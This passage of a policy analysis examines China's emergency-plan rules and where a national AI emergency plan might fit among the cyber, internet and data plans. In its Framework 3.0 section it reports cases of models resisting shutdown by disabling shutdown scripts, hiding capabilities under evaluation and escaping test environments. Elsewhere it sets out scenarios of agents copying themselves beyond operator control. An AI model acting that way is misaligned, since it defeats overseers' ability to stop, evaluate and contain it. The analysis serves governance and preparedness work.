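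The CAC could do something similar for an AI plan without an amendment to the Plan Measures, because Article 40 lets central departments write their own rules for managing plans. The Ministry of Transport (2024) used the Plan Measures as one basis for *城市轨道交通运营突发事件应急演练管理办法*, its rules on emergency exercises for urban railways. The rules cover collisions, derailments, equipment failures and passenger surges, and make city transport authorities responsible for supervising the exercises. Where a line crosses a city boundary, the authorities on both sides must work together. Comparable rules for AI could require a yearly tabletop exercise and leave the field exercise on the three-year cycle.

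### Who decides that the risk has changed

Under the third circumstance in Article 35, the responsible body must revise the plan promptly if AI risks change substantially, whatever the date of the last assessment. This would be the usual answer to the worry about three-year cycles, and on paper it is complete, but it depends on somebody recognising that the risks have changed.

Article 35 does not say who makes that decision. Only the sixth circumstance mentions a judgement, that of the body that made the plan. Under the third, whether the risk has changed is a question of fact, so a department that overlooked a change would still be in breach. In practice the same department almost certainly decides, because Article 34 makes it responsible for assessing the plan. Article 37 allows other departments, companies, social organisations and citizens to suggest revisions. A developer that found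 an alarming capability in its own model could therefore suggest one, but the department has no duty to reply.

Higher bodies have some ways to intervene. The State Council approves the national work plan for revisions, so it can order a revision. MEM could use its power to interpret the Plan Measures under Article 42 to explain what counts as a substantial change in risk. A department could do the same for its own field in rules under Article 40. Such a definition might refer to a type of capability, or to the number of hospitals and power companies that rely on one model. Without a definition, a department that prefers to wait can always argue that the change is not yet substantial.

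The spread of OpenClaw, which led MIIT to warn users in early 2026, is a difficult case. An official could defend calling it either a substantial change in the risks or one more piece of vulnerable software, and Article 35 provides no way to decide between the two.

Section 5.6 of the Overall Plan provides for holding people to account if they fail to write or revise plans as required, or fail to hold regular exercises, but it leaves the penalties to other rules. It is much easier to prove that no exercise has been held in three years than to prove that someone should have noticed a change in risk.

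After a disaster, the pressure to revise a plan comes from outside. For an especially major emergency, section 3.4.2 provides for a State Council investigation team, or a department authorised by the central leadership, to establish the causes, review the response and propose improvements. Local authorities also review the previous year's emergencies in their area. Under section 5.4, authorities are to adjust plans in the light of real emergencies and exercises. The section does not include monitoring results, although the Overall Plan refers to AI only in connection with monitoring. Officials can still act on monitoring results under Article 35, but those who monitor AI have no duty to tell a plan's drafters that it is out of date. This is a weakness for a hazard that has not yet caused a major emergency.

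### Plans that are hard to use

The rules on exercises and assessment respond to problems that the government acknowledges. The MEM official said that some plans were hard to use, and that exercises were not realistic enough and achieved too little. The official gave no figures, but an admission by the ministry responsible for the system is fairly strong evidence that the problems are widespread enough to matter.

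Jiang Chuansheng, Zhang Jian and Hu Cheng (2024), in *突发事件应急预案的若干理论与实践问题思辨*, look for the causes of weak plans in the way officials produce them. They discuss the gap between the drafting group described in the rules and the people who do the work, how far risk assessment shapes the text, and how to tell whether a plan is effective. Their main recommendation is to treat planning as a process that continues throughout a plan's life, and to stop judging it by the finished document. Zhang works in the office of Beijing's emergency management bureau that handles plans, so the article draws on some practical experience. It explains how weak plans come about better than it shows how common they are. You Zhibin's criticism of unclear command is based on actual disasters, but these are extreme cases and provide little evidence about the average county plan.

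Even county and university plans reuse wording from higher-level plans. The 2023 cyber plan of Cangxi County, Sichuan (*苍溪县网络安全事件应急预案（试行）*), and that of the China University of Mining and Technology (*中国矿业大学网络安全事件应急预案*) define a cybersecurity incident in almost the same words. Both refer to human causes, defects or failures in software and hardware, and natural disasters, then give nearly the same list of incident types. The university attributes its definition to the national cyber plan and the education sector's cyber plan.

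This kind of copying is mostly harmless, and the rules partly require it. Drafts have to fit the plans above them, and officials could not compare reports if every county defined an incident differently. Copying becomes a problem when drafters also copy the parts that should be local. Cangxi's first criterion for an incident of the highest grade is especially serious damage to "important" systems that paralyses them over a wide area. A duty officer would still have to work out which of the county's systems are important. The university's plan is far more specific. It puts a failure of key network equipment in the highest grade if it keeps the whole campus offline for more than 36 hours, and in the second grade if it does so for more than 24 hours.

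The university's precision creates a different problem, because it applies the national label "especially major" to an outage on one campus, which would be very minor on a national scale. Two plans are too few to show how often either problem occurs, but they suggest that many lower-level plans would copy the wording of a national AI plan, including any definition that its drafters got wrong.

The 2024 revision of the Plan Measures specified the groundwork for drafting plans and the points to cover when evaluating exercises, and simplified the requirements for villages and small businesses. It also set up a shared database of plans, which should make wholesale copying easier to spot if someone checks for it. The MEM official described a move towards drafting plans around constructed scenarios, and a national standard on the method, GB/T 46791—2025, *应急预案情景构建方法* (2025), came into force on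 1 July 2026. The standard covers selecting scenarios, identifying the tasks and capabilities each one requires, and assessing and revising the plan. Drafters who have to work out which tasks a particular scenario creates will find it harder to rely on copied text. However, "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so departments don't have to follow it.

### The 2026 round of revisions

The MEM official called in 2024 for a new round of plan-making. The current national round also affects city plans. In its March 2026 notice, the Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau told lead departments to add to or adjust their revision schedules as the national plans above them changed.

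The other public signs point to familiar hazards, including the earthquake service's revisions that Huang Taoming reported. In another January 2026 report, on the national emergency management conference, Huang listed MEM's priorities for 2026 as natural disasters, workplace safety, disaster warnings, grassroots emergency management and fire safety. The list did not include cyber incidents or AI. Xinhua's summary of the emergency programme for 2026–2030 does not mention revising emergency plans.

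MEM's silence on cyber and AI proves little, because the CAC leads on cyber incidents and would normally draft those plans. As of 4 December 2026, a brief search found no list of the national plans in the revision round, no national AI emergency plan and no revised national cyber plan. The missing list is weak evidence because the duty to publish covers finished plans, not work plans. The absence of the plans themselves is stronger evidence, although a draft could be in preparation.

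Since 2024 China has revised the Emergency Response Law, replaced the Overall Plan and amended the Cybersecurity Law, which now includes provisions on AI. Substantial changes to relevant laws and higher plans are the first circumstance in which Article 35 requires a plan to be revised, and they are much easier to establish than a change in risk. If the CAC accepts that these changes are substantial for the national cyber plan, it has to revise the plan whether or not anyone decides that AI has changed the risks, and it could deal with AI in the same revision.

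## Existing national plans that cover part of an AI emergency

The national cyber plan already covers some AI emergencies, whether or not the CAC revises it. Two MIIT plans, one for the public internet and one for data, would cover others. The scope of the three plans depends on how they define an incident and on which body leads when several could claim responsibility.

### What the lead bodies are responsible for

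Section 2.1 of the Overall Plan describes the lead bodies' roles in different terms. The CAC coordinates the handling of cybersecurity, network data security and information security emergencies, and the Ministry of Public Security does the same for "major" social safety emergencies. MEM also organises and guides the response in its field, while the National Health Commission is described only as responsible for health emergency work.

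These verbs establish little on their own, because special plans set out the detailed duties. The CAC's coordinating role includes only what such a plan assigns to it, so it matters whether the 2017 cyber plan is a special plan.

MIIT isn't among the lead bodies in section 2.1, but section 4.1 lists it with the cyberspace authorities and the police among the departments that should build specialised emergency teams in their own sectors. In a large incident, the CAC would probably coordinate while MIIT dealt with many of the telecoms and internet companies.

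Section 1.3 puts all three digital types under accidents, even though many cyber incidents are deliberate. A government leading the response can therefore use the powers in Article 73 of the Emergency Response Law, such as banning the use of equipment. Article 74 provides other powers for social safety incidents, which include terrorism and criminal cases. Under it, the government can control buildings, equipment and the supply of power and water in a given area. Officials could probably use either article to shut down a data centre, but neither mentions software or online services.

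### The 2017 cyber plan

The National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Plan (国家网络安全事件应急预案, here the cyber plan) reached governments at every level in early January 2017, and the CAC published it on 27 June, according to *National Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan Released Publicly*, a notice by USITO, a trade association of American technology companies in China. The plan implements the Cybersecurity Law's requirement for an emergency response mechanism. In May 2017, a global ransomware attack paralysed payment systems at Chinese petrol stations and encrypted papers at colleges (Xinhua, 2017). The attack came too late to have prompted the plan, but it may have encouraged the CAC to publish it.

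The office of the Party's Central Leading Group for Cyberspace Affairs issued the plan, according to Xinhua's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017). The group has since become the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose office is the CAC.

The national plan counts a hack or software fault as an incident only if it harms networks, information systems or their data and has a negative effect on society. The China University of Mining and Technology's plan repeats this definition. Cangxi County's plan leaves incidents involving harmful information content to a separate special plan. If the national plan makes the same exception, widespread AI-generated rumours would fall outside its response procedures, though the CAC would probably still coordinate under the heading of information security.

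Warnings and responses have four levels. Reuters (2017) reported that the warnings run from blue up to red, and that departments must open international channels of communication when there is a sudden international security threat. According to Xinhua, serious incidents lead to an emergency headquarters, 24-hour monitoring and joint work by several departments. The Star's *China rolls out national cyber threat response plan* (2017) reported that provinces must upgrade their networks and form expert response teams within a centralised reporting system.

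Xinhua also reported penalties for anyone who conceals an incident or fails to carry out the plan's measures, but did not single out companies. Baoqing County in Heilongjiang based its 2023 plan, *宝清县网络安全事件应急预案*, on the national one. The county plan has a separate section on the duties of network operators and of companies that provide network products and services, and an AI developer could be both.

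For the size of incident that would count as a national emergency, the best public guide is *网络安全事件分级指南*, a set of grading criteria. It appears to be an annex to the draft incident-reporting rules that the CAC released in December 2023, so the final rules may use different numbers. An incident normally belongs in the highest grade, "especially major", if it does any of the following:

- puts critical information infrastructure completely out of action for six hours, or stops its main functions for 24 hours;
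- disrupts the work and lives of at least 30% of the people in one province;
- affects water, power, fuel, heating or travel for more than 10 million people;
- leaks the personal information of more than 100 million people;
- causes direct economic losses of more than 100 million yuan.

Other criteria cover attacks on official websites and the spread of harmful content through hacked sites. Most of the criteria measure damage, and none depends on whether AI played a part. A six-hour failure of a power grid's control network would receive the same grade whether an AI system, a human hacker or a burst water pipe caused it.

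The cyber plan is probably still in force. Baoqing cited it as a basis in September 2023, and a brief search in December 2026 found no newer edition. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Law* (2025), shows that the October 2025 amendments kept the law's chapter on monitoring, early warning and emergency response. However, the guide for classifying incidents has a new edition. Baoqing's plan relies on the 2007 edition, while *政务部门信息安全应急预案编制指南*, a 2025 draft Beijing standard for government departments' information security plans, refers to the 2023 edition. If the change is substantial, it gives the CAC another reason to revise the cyber plan under Article 35 of the Plan Measures.

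### Whether the cyber plan is a special plan

Under Article 25 of the Plan Measures, the State Council's General Office or an emergency command body would issue a national special plan, but a Party office issued the cyber plan. That office coordinates policy all year round, so it is hard to describe as an emergency command body, and its name on the plan does not show that the State Council approved the text. The cyber plan therefore does not clearly meet the formal requirements for a national special plan, although it predates the current Measures, which replaced a 2013 version.

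The plan's content makes it a special plan. It sets up joint work by several departments, which is the test in Article 9, and gives tasks to the provinces. Local practice also supports this classification, but only weakly, because a county is free to write a special plan on a subject that a departmental plan covers nationally. In Baoqing, the county government approved the cyber plan and its office issued it, which is the procedure Article 25 now prescribes for local special plans. An older Shanghai plan, *上海市网络与信息安全事件专项应急预案*, has "special emergency plan" in its title, though it was based on an earlier national plan for network and information security.

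The Overall Plan, which the Central Committee and the State Council issued a year after the Plan Measures, provides stronger evidence. Section 1.4 refers to the emergency plans of "Party committees and governments", with special plans as one kind. The Plan Measures had described a special plan as the plan of a "people's government", which would seem to exclude a Party body. Section 2.1 of the Overall Plan also implies that special plans set out the lead bodies' duties. The 2017 plan is the obvious candidate for the special plan that sets out the CAC's duties in cybersecurity.

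It is also normal in this field for a Party office to run a response that involves many departments. Under Shanghai's 2019 cyber plan, the office of the city Party committee's cyberspace commission plans, coordinates and organises the response, and the commission's leaders decide who commands it (Shanghai Municipality (2019), *Emergency Response Plan of the Shanghai Municipality for Network Security Incidents*).

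The cyber plan most plausibly functions as a special plan under the name of a Party office. This is an inference, and a record of State Council approval would settle it. MIIT treated the cyber plan as a higher-level plan when it wrote its own plan for the internet later in 2017.

### MIIT's plan for the public internet

MIIT's Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan for Public Internet is dated 14 November 2017. USITO's *MIIT Issues Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan for Public Internet* gives 23 November as the issue date, which may be when MIIT released it. MIIT issued the plan to implement the CAC's plan in its own sector, so it is almost certainly a departmental plan. China Justice Observer's *Contingency Plans on Public Internet Safety Emergency*, an entry in a legal database, still listed it as valid in April 2026.

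The plan covers telecoms carriers, organisations that manage domain names, and internet companies, including those that run industrial internet platforms. It deals with network interruptions, system failures, data leaks and virus infections, which USITO's summary describes as the results of cyberattacks, intrusions, malicious programs "and others". The plan includes events that could cause serious social harm, even if they have not yet done so. A company that provides an AI service over the internet would probably count as an internet company, though USITO's summary does not mention AI.

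A Cybersecurity Emergency Response Office, led by the CAC and MIIT, coordinates the other authorities involved (CMS's *MIIT publishes the emergency response plan for cybersecurity incidents*, a law firm's note). As in the cyber plan, incidents come in four levels. Examples at the top level include most of the country's internet users losing access, a sharp slowdown in the system that directs traffic to ".cn" addresses, and a nationwide virus outbreak. A popular chatbot could fail for a week without matching any of these examples, so its failure would reach the top level only under the general clause on other incidents that cause, or may cause, serious damage.

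MIIT also has a guide to handling incidents in industrial control systems, the computers that run factory machinery (*工业控制系统信息安全事件应急管理工作指南*, in force since July 2017). Industrial companies are to write emergency plans, hold regular exercises, respond to incidents immediately and send MIIT a written summary within 30 days of finishing the response. They can ask for technical help if their own staff cannot handle an incident, and MIIT can send a team to the site. The guide sets out what companies should plan for, but it is not itself an emergency plan.

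### MIIT's plan for data

MIIT issued its trial data security plan, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, on 29 October 2024, according to *China* (2024), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. The plan took effect on 1 November, the same day as the revised Emergency Response Law. It covers incidents in the industrial, telecoms and radio sectors in which data is altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used, harming national security, the public interest or someone's lawful rights. Other rules cover military data, state secrets, government data, the defence industry and the tobacco industry.

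This also appears to be a departmental plan, because it covers MIIT's own field and MIIT interprets and revises it. Who commands the response depends on the grade of the incident.

| Grade of incident | Response level | Who starts the response | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | I | The national data security coordination mechanism, or MIIT with its cybersecurity leading group's approval | MIIT's data security mechanism, under the leading group |
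| Major | II | MIIT's data security mechanism | MIIT's data security mechanism |
| Larger (较大) | III | The local industry regulator | The local industry regulator |
| General | IV | The company itself | The company itself |

MIIT's Cybersecurity Administration runs the ministry's mechanism from day to day. When a local regulator judges an incident to be major or especially major, it must report to the mechanism by telephone within 10 minutes and in writing within 30.

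The plan gives companies much more specific duties than press reports of the 2017 cyber plan describe. A company that handles data in MIIT's field must:

- write its own plan for data incidents and hold exercises;
- judge the grade of an incident itself, and immediately report anything "larger" or worse to the local regulator;
- also report immediately if it thinks such an incident may be coming;
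- start its response at once, restore or trace the data, and keep the evidence;
- after a major or especially major incident, send the regulator a report on causes, losses and lessons within five working days.

In a level I response, the head of the company must personally set up the team that deals with the incident. Companies with "important" or "core" data, the two most sensitive categories, must also assess their risks every year. Regulators can summon or penalise a company that does not follow the plan.

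MIIT should in principle assess the plan every year, which is an existing example of the shorter review cycle an AI plan might need.

The line of command above MIIT is unclear. The data plan places MIIT under a national data security coordination mechanism and does not mention the CAC. Four months later, the Overall Plan made the CAC the coordinator for network data security emergencies. The two arrangements may fit together in practice, but neither plan explains how. In a large data theft, MIIT could receive instructions from the coordination mechanism while the CAC coordinated the same emergency.

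### How four AI emergencies would fit

The published plans do not mention any of the four events below by name, so every entry in the table is an inference from the plans' definitions. The inference is strongest for the cyberattack and weakest for the event involving a system that nobody has hacked.

| Event | Plan most likely to apply | Likely lead body | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
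| Someone steals or tampers with a model | MIIT's data plan; also the cyber plan if the network or its data suffers harm | MIIT in its own sector; the CAC for a national emergency | Misuse of the stolen copy |
| An AI system carries out a cyberattack | The cyber plan; also MIIT's internet plan for companies in its field | The CAC | Shutting off the attacking model |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | None of the three | The National Health Commission for an outbreak; the Ministry of Public Security for the crime | The model and its other users |
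| A system acts beyond its operator's control, with no intrusion | The cyber plan, if a fault harms networks or data; otherwise none of the three clearly applies | The CAC if the cyber plan applies; otherwise depends on the harm | Loss of control before any harm |

### A stolen or tampered model

A trained AI model is stored as files of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. These files are data in the ordinary sense, and the reporting form in MIIT's data plan has a box for research and development data. Stealing the weights would therefore seem to count as illegal acquisition of data, and altering them as tampering. The plan does not define which companies count as handling data in MIIT's field. A software company that trains models probably does, but confirming this would require checking MIIT's separate rules on data security management.

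The grade of a theft is harder to predict. A theft that causes direct losses of 200 million yuan would be especially major under the CAC's draft grading criteria, which set the threshold at 100 million, but only major under MIIT's plan, which sets it at one billion. MIIT would therefore start a level II response instead of level I. Officials would also have trouble establishing the loss, because the developer would still have its original model. Both documents have a general clause that could raise the grade on other grounds. MIIT's includes incidents that "may cause" especially serious harm, which would let officials consider what the thief could do with the model.

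The plan's response measures suit tampering much better than theft. If someone has inserted a hidden instruction into a model that hospitals use, the developer can restore a clean copy and trace the change, as the plan requires. If the model is stolen, restoring data does nothing about the copy on someone else's computers. The plan allows for international cooperation and public warnings, but nobody is assigned to work out what the stolen model can do and warn the likely targets.

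### A cyberattack carried out by AI

A cyberattack that uses AI is the easiest case. The cyber plan defines an incident by the harm to networks and data and includes cyberattacks as a category, so it applies whether a person typed each command or an AI agent chose the steps. MIIT's internet plan would also apply if the attack brought down a telecoms network, and MIIT's industrial guide would cover an attack on factory control systems. The police would investigate the crime.

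The plans mainly organise the defence of the systems under attack. Suppose the attacker is using a commercial AI service whose provider is in Hangzhou, and the damaged systems are in Lanzhou. Closing the attacker's account might be the quickest way to stop the attack, but the provider has suffered no incident of its own. Article 78 of the Emergency Response Law requires organisations in the place where the emergency happens to obey government orders, even if they are not the victim. Lanzhou would probably have to go through Hangzhou's government or a national body to reach the provider. Article 83 is more helpful because it lets governments at county level and above require organisations to provide information needed for the response, without the same limit on location.

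If the attacker has downloaded a model and is running it on private computers, no company can switch it off. Responders would then repair systems and block traffic, as they would in an ordinary cyberattack. The existing plans are strongest here, although an AI attack could strike so many targets at once that the expert teams run out of people.

### Help with a biological weapon

None of the three digital plans fits a case where a model gives instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, because the model has not damaged any network or data and may have worked exactly as built. Officials could make a plan fit by treating the model's answers as harmful information content, but that would stretch a category that seems to concern what circulates among the public.

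It is clear who would lead the response to the weapon itself. If people fell ill, the National Health Commission would be responsible for the health emergency. The Emergency Response Law gives priority to the Law on the Prevention and Treatment of Infectious Diseases where that law has its own rules. If the police found a plot before anyone released the pathogen, the Ministry of Public Security would lead. Plans for epidemics and terrorism would supply the detailed procedures, whether or not the attacker had used AI.

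Linking this response with the AI company is difficult. Investigators could use Article 83 to demand the user's records. But the text of the Overall Plan does not assign the health authorities or the police to find out whether the model gave other people the same help, or to decide whether the service should stay online. The CAC regulates public AI services and would be the natural body to ask. Section 1.3 calls for overall coordination when emergencies of different types overlap, but it does not specify whether a public health emergency caused by AI also counts as a digital emergency.

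### A system beyond its operator's control

If a company's AI agent deletes a supplier's database while trying to finish a task, and no hacker is involved, the cyber plan probably applies because it covers incidents caused by software defects and faults. The older Shanghai plan also counts a failure of the software itself as an incident. MIIT's data plan could also apply, since its definition of an incident includes destroyed data and does not require an outside attacker.

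An official could classify an agent that destroys a customer's database as defective software, whatever the reason it did so. That reading seems reasonable, though one could object that the agent had no fault, because its code ran normally and it did what its training had made likely, which was not what the operator wanted. A revised cyber plan could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that adopts the official's reading.

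The plan that applies may also depend on where the damage occurs. If an AI system that controls a chemical plant caused an explosion, the response would look like the response to any other industrial accident. *国家安全生产事故灾难应急预案*, a national plan for workplace accidents, covers accidents that kill at least 30 people or cause direct losses of at least 100 million yuan. The State Council's Work Safety Committee coordinates the response. The plan cites the old version of the Overall Plan, so it may have been replaced too, but MEM would lead either way.

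The existing plans are hardest to apply to an AI system that has escaped control but has not yet caused harm, such as an agent that copies itself to rented servers and keeps working after its operator tries to stop it. The Emergency Response Law covers events that "may cause" serious harm, but the cyber plan covers only events that actually harm networks or data. MIIT's internet plan covers potential harm, but to use it, officials would have to treat the agent as a malicious program, even though nobody wrote it with malice, or rely on the "others" category in the plan's list of causes.

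If the agent had access to sensitive data, its operator might have to warn the local regulator of a coming incident under MIIT's data plan. Otherwise, the published plans name no lead body for this case, and TC260's response guide cannot appoint one because it is non-binding. Cloud companies, telecoms carriers, the police and foreign governments might have to act within hours to find the copies, while officials were still deciding whether the case was an emergency.

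## Which national level an AI plan would occupy

The existing national plans name no clear lead body for an AI system that has escaped its operator's control but has not yet caused damage. The central authorities could fill that gap with a new national special plan, an AI annex to the national cyber plan, or a departmental plan from the CAC or MIIT. They could also rely on separate plans for sectors such as health, finance and transport, or write a catastrophe plan (巨灾应急预案) for extreme cases.

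A brief search on 4 December 2026 found no published argument for any of these placements. The arguments for each one therefore have to be based on the rules on emergency plans and on what officials and researchers have said about AI risk.

### General calls and specific proposals

Xi Jinping returned to the subject at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, calling for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, according to am730's *習近平世界人工智能大會發表主旨講話 「AI非某國獨奏應全球合作交響」* (2026). The April 2025 formula did not include laws. But Xi was describing what all countries should do, as one of four points on global governance, so the speech is weak evidence about any domestic plan.

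Government bodies have been more specific about AI risks than about emergency plans. In May 2026 the CAC, MIIT and the national economic planning agency issued a policy on AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, proposed a platform for supervising AI safety, along with better monitoring and regular guidance on risks (HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*). Neither article mentions a government emergency plan.

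Researchers have mostly written about the duties of companies. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers adopt frontier safety policies, advance commitments to take specified precautions when a model reaches specified dangerous capabilities. They assign these policies to prevention and monitoring, the first two phases of emergency management, and accept that response and recovery need further measures. They do not discuss which government plan should contain those measures. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model AI law, which they cite, would also place duties on companies, requiring providers to assess risks before and during deployment and manage them through "safety risk management systems".

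Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, covered other expert drafts of an AI law in the 15 October 2026 issue of its newsletter, AI Safety in China. The December search did not include the text of those drafts, so one of them could propose a level for an AI plan. Otherwise, Miao Wei's article in the *People's Daily* comes closest to such a proposal, though he did not call the mechanism he wanted a special plan.

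### What Framework 3.0 adds

TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee drafted it under the CAC's guidance, with research institutes, specialist bodies and companies. Like the 2024 and 2025 versions, it is guidance, not regulation.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes the emergency response system among its principles. Principle 1.5 repeats Xi's July sentence on laws, monitoring, warning and response almost word for word, but does not specify a kind of plan, a lead body or a date. The opening of the same chapter also calls for research into common guidelines for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI.

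The chapter on risks is more useful to anyone drafting an emergency plan, because it describes what could go wrong. One box cites industry reports of models that

- refused to stop when users told them to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script;
- noticed that they were under evaluation and hid what they could do;
- broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores, and intruded into real systems outside it.

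TC260 also raises the risk that agents could begin with a legitimate task and end up attacking information systems on their own. In severe cases, it says, this could cause large cybersecurity incidents without warning. The framework's section on AI in robots, vehicles and industrial equipment covers possible harms such as injuries, disrupted production and failures that spread from one machine to a whole group.

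TC260 does not vouch for the reports in the box, so they show what the committee takes seriously, not how often such incidents happen. Still, the framework is strong evidence that Chinese officials think AI emergencies include more than deepfakes and leaked data. Two weeks before its release, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, asked for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack external production systems, The Standard reported.

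The framework also includes risk levels. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, describes five, which regulators are to develop into detailed rules for each industry. Unlike emergency grades, these levels describe how much danger a use of AI could pose, before anything has happened. An emergency plan could use them to decide which systems to watch, but would still need separate criteria for grading actual harm.

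The state broadcaster's account (*CNR's 《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面 (2026)*) mentions internal management rules and emergency procedures to help companies detect, locate and deal with a problem. It describes the government's role as improving rules and standards and strengthening monitoring and assessment. These roles leave open who takes command when a company cannot handle the problem alone.

### Four questions for five placements

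An AI plan would be useful at a given level only if it bound the departments needed for a response and put one of them in charge. How quickly officials could issue and change the plan also matters, as does whether it would cover harm outside computer networks. The table gives short answers, all inferred from the rules.

| Placement | Binds the departments needed? | Likely lead | Speed | Harm outside networks? |
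|---|---|---|---|---|
| New special plan | Yes | CAC, perhaps under a more senior leader | Slow to issue and to change | Yes, if the drafters include it |
| Annex to the cyber plan | Probably | CAC | Somewhat faster | Only by linking to other plans |
| Departmental plan | Only those that sign it | CAC or MIIT | Fast | Very little |
| Sector plans | Each binds its own sector | Each sector's regulator | Varies by sector | Yes, one sector at a time |
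| Catastrophe plan | Depends on who approves it | The department that writes it | Depends on who approves it | Yes, but only extreme harm |

### A new special plan

The argument for a special plan has three premises:

1. The response to a severe AI emergency needs several departments that cannot give each other orders.
2. Only a plan with approval from above those departments can settle their duties in advance.
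3. No existing plan does this for AI, and none could easily do it.

The first premise is easy to defend for severe cases, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help, where the health authorities, the police and an AI regulator would all have to respond. Experts whom CNR consulted about Framework 3.0 said more generally that AI risks often cross regions and industries, and that no single party can cope alone. Most AI incidents will be much smaller, and one regulator will be able to handle them. This is a reason to set a high threshold for the plan's response levels, as plans for earthquakes and floods do, but not a reason to go without a plan.

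The second premise follows from the approval rules, since a joint departmental plan binds only the departments that sign it. The Party leadership can tell ministries to cooperate at any time, and in a real disaster it would. But a plan is supposed to settle such matters beforehand, when there is time to discover, for example, that the hospital authorities and the network regulator disagree about who should contact whom.

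The third premise is the easiest to dispute. One could argue that AI is a cause of emergencies, not a type of emergency. Faulty wiring causes fires, but it doesn't need its own national plan, because the fire service does the same work whatever started the fire. By the same reasoning, an epidemic caused by AI would fall under the epidemic plan, and a blackout caused by AI would fall under the plan for power cuts.

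This objection supports leaving most of the rescue work to other plans, but it does not rule out an AI plan, because China already has plans for specific causes of emergencies. Earthquakes also lead to fires, injuries and blackouts, yet they have their own national plan because some of the work arises only after earthquakes. An AI plan would be justified in the same way if AI emergencies create tasks that no other plan assigns. They seem to create at least three: stopping the system, finding other copies of it, and warning others who depend on the same model. The existing digital plans cover parts of stopping the system and warning others when a network is damaged, but they do not clearly assign any of the three tasks when an AI system causes harm by giving advice or controlling a machine.

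The CAC is the obvious lead, since it coordinates digital emergencies and guided the drafting of Framework 3.0, but it has no ambulances, factories or police. Under the Overall Plan, the Party leadership and the State Council can put a senior leader in charge of a national command body, while the department responsible for the field coordinates the work. The CAC could serve as the office of such a body without having to command the health ministry.

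The main drawback is delay. Someone would first have to make AI a type of emergency with a lead department, or at least treat it as one. Every department with a task would then have to agree to the draft. Keeping technical detail in departmental handbooks would make later changes easier, but the first edition would still take a long time.

### An annex to the national cyber plan

An annex to the cyber plan would avoid the question of who leads, because the CAC already coordinates cyber emergencies. The plan already gives tasks to several departments and the provinces, and recent legal changes give the CAC reasons to revise it anyway. The case for an annex also depends on the forecast that the first serious AI emergencies will mainly affect computer systems.

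Decent evidence supports that forecast. The escape that Wang Lihong warned of is a cyber event. Chen Yixin's article described advanced American models as a serious danger to China's critical information infrastructure. Researchers said that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot, got past the controls of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026 (The Standard). An emergency involving a robot or a biological weapon could still come first, but the evidence suggests that an annex would cover the cases that most worry Chinese officials now.

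China also tends to regulate AI by adding to existing rules. In discussing the Cybersecurity Law's new AI provisions, AI Safety in China described a broader strategy of embedding AI in existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law. Officials may well take the same approach to emergency plans, though what legislators do with laws is only indirect evidence of what the drafters of a plan would do.

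TC260's response guide sorts AI incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks. It ranks their severity partly by the importance of the affected services and data and by the size of business losses (MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025)). The CAC could adapt those categories for an annex instead of inventing new ones, which would give some of the guide's content the force of a plan.

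The main objection is that cybersecurity is the wrong model for AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, wrote in its *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书 (2026)* that AI risks arise in more varied and complex places than traditional network and data risks, that testing is harder, and that traditional management methods are hard to apply. A duty officer trained on the cyber plan looks for an intruder, a virus or a broken server, but an AI system could give thousands of patients the wrong dose without any of these being present.

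An annex could deal with part of this. It could state that an AI system acting beyond its operator's control counts as an incident, even if nobody has attacked it, and that the response begins before any damage occurs. It could also require the CAC to alert the health or transport authorities when people are at risk. It could not easily give those authorities new duties, because the plan would still be about cybersecurity. If the drafters widened the plan's subject to include wrong doses and runaway vehicles, the annex would in effect be a special plan for AI.

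An annex might not save much time either. It would need a new trigger and new grading criteria, which is too large a change for the simplified revision procedure in Article 36 of the Plan Measures. Most of the time saved would come from having a settled lead body and an existing text, which would give the departments less to argue about, but they would still need approvals. It is unclear which approvals apply, because a Party office issued the 2017 plan. That office has left the plan in place for almost ten years, so a fast revision is possible but has not happened before.

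### A departmental plan by the CAC or MIIT

A department could write a plan for the AI companies it supervises, then approve and revise it at its own meetings. The argument for a departmental plan is that the first hours matter most, and most of what must happen then is digital: stopping the system, cutting its connections and warning the organisations it has reached. The departments that regulate networks and AI services can arrange much of that without hospitals or rescue teams.

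The response to the OpenClaw agent in early 2026 gives this some support. As the agent spread, MIIT's vulnerability database published a warning in February, and the national computer emergency team followed in March. In the same weeks, regulators moved to restrict the agent in state-owned companies and government agencies, as Zhang and colleagues recount. The agencies acted without an AI emergency plan at any level. The case shows that digital regulators can act fast within their own field, but it shows little about a severe emergency, because nobody had to treat casualties or find copies that were still doing damage.

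Either the CAC or MIIT could write the plan. The CAC has authority over public AI services and over TC260, which *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes as one of the bodies under it. MIIT has closer links with telecoms carriers and cloud companies, local regulators to carry out its instructions, and a recent data plan to use as a model. A joint plan would combine these strengths. The May 2026 policy on agents shows that the two can issue a document together, although a chain of command between ministries is harder to agree on than a policy that mostly gives duties to developers.

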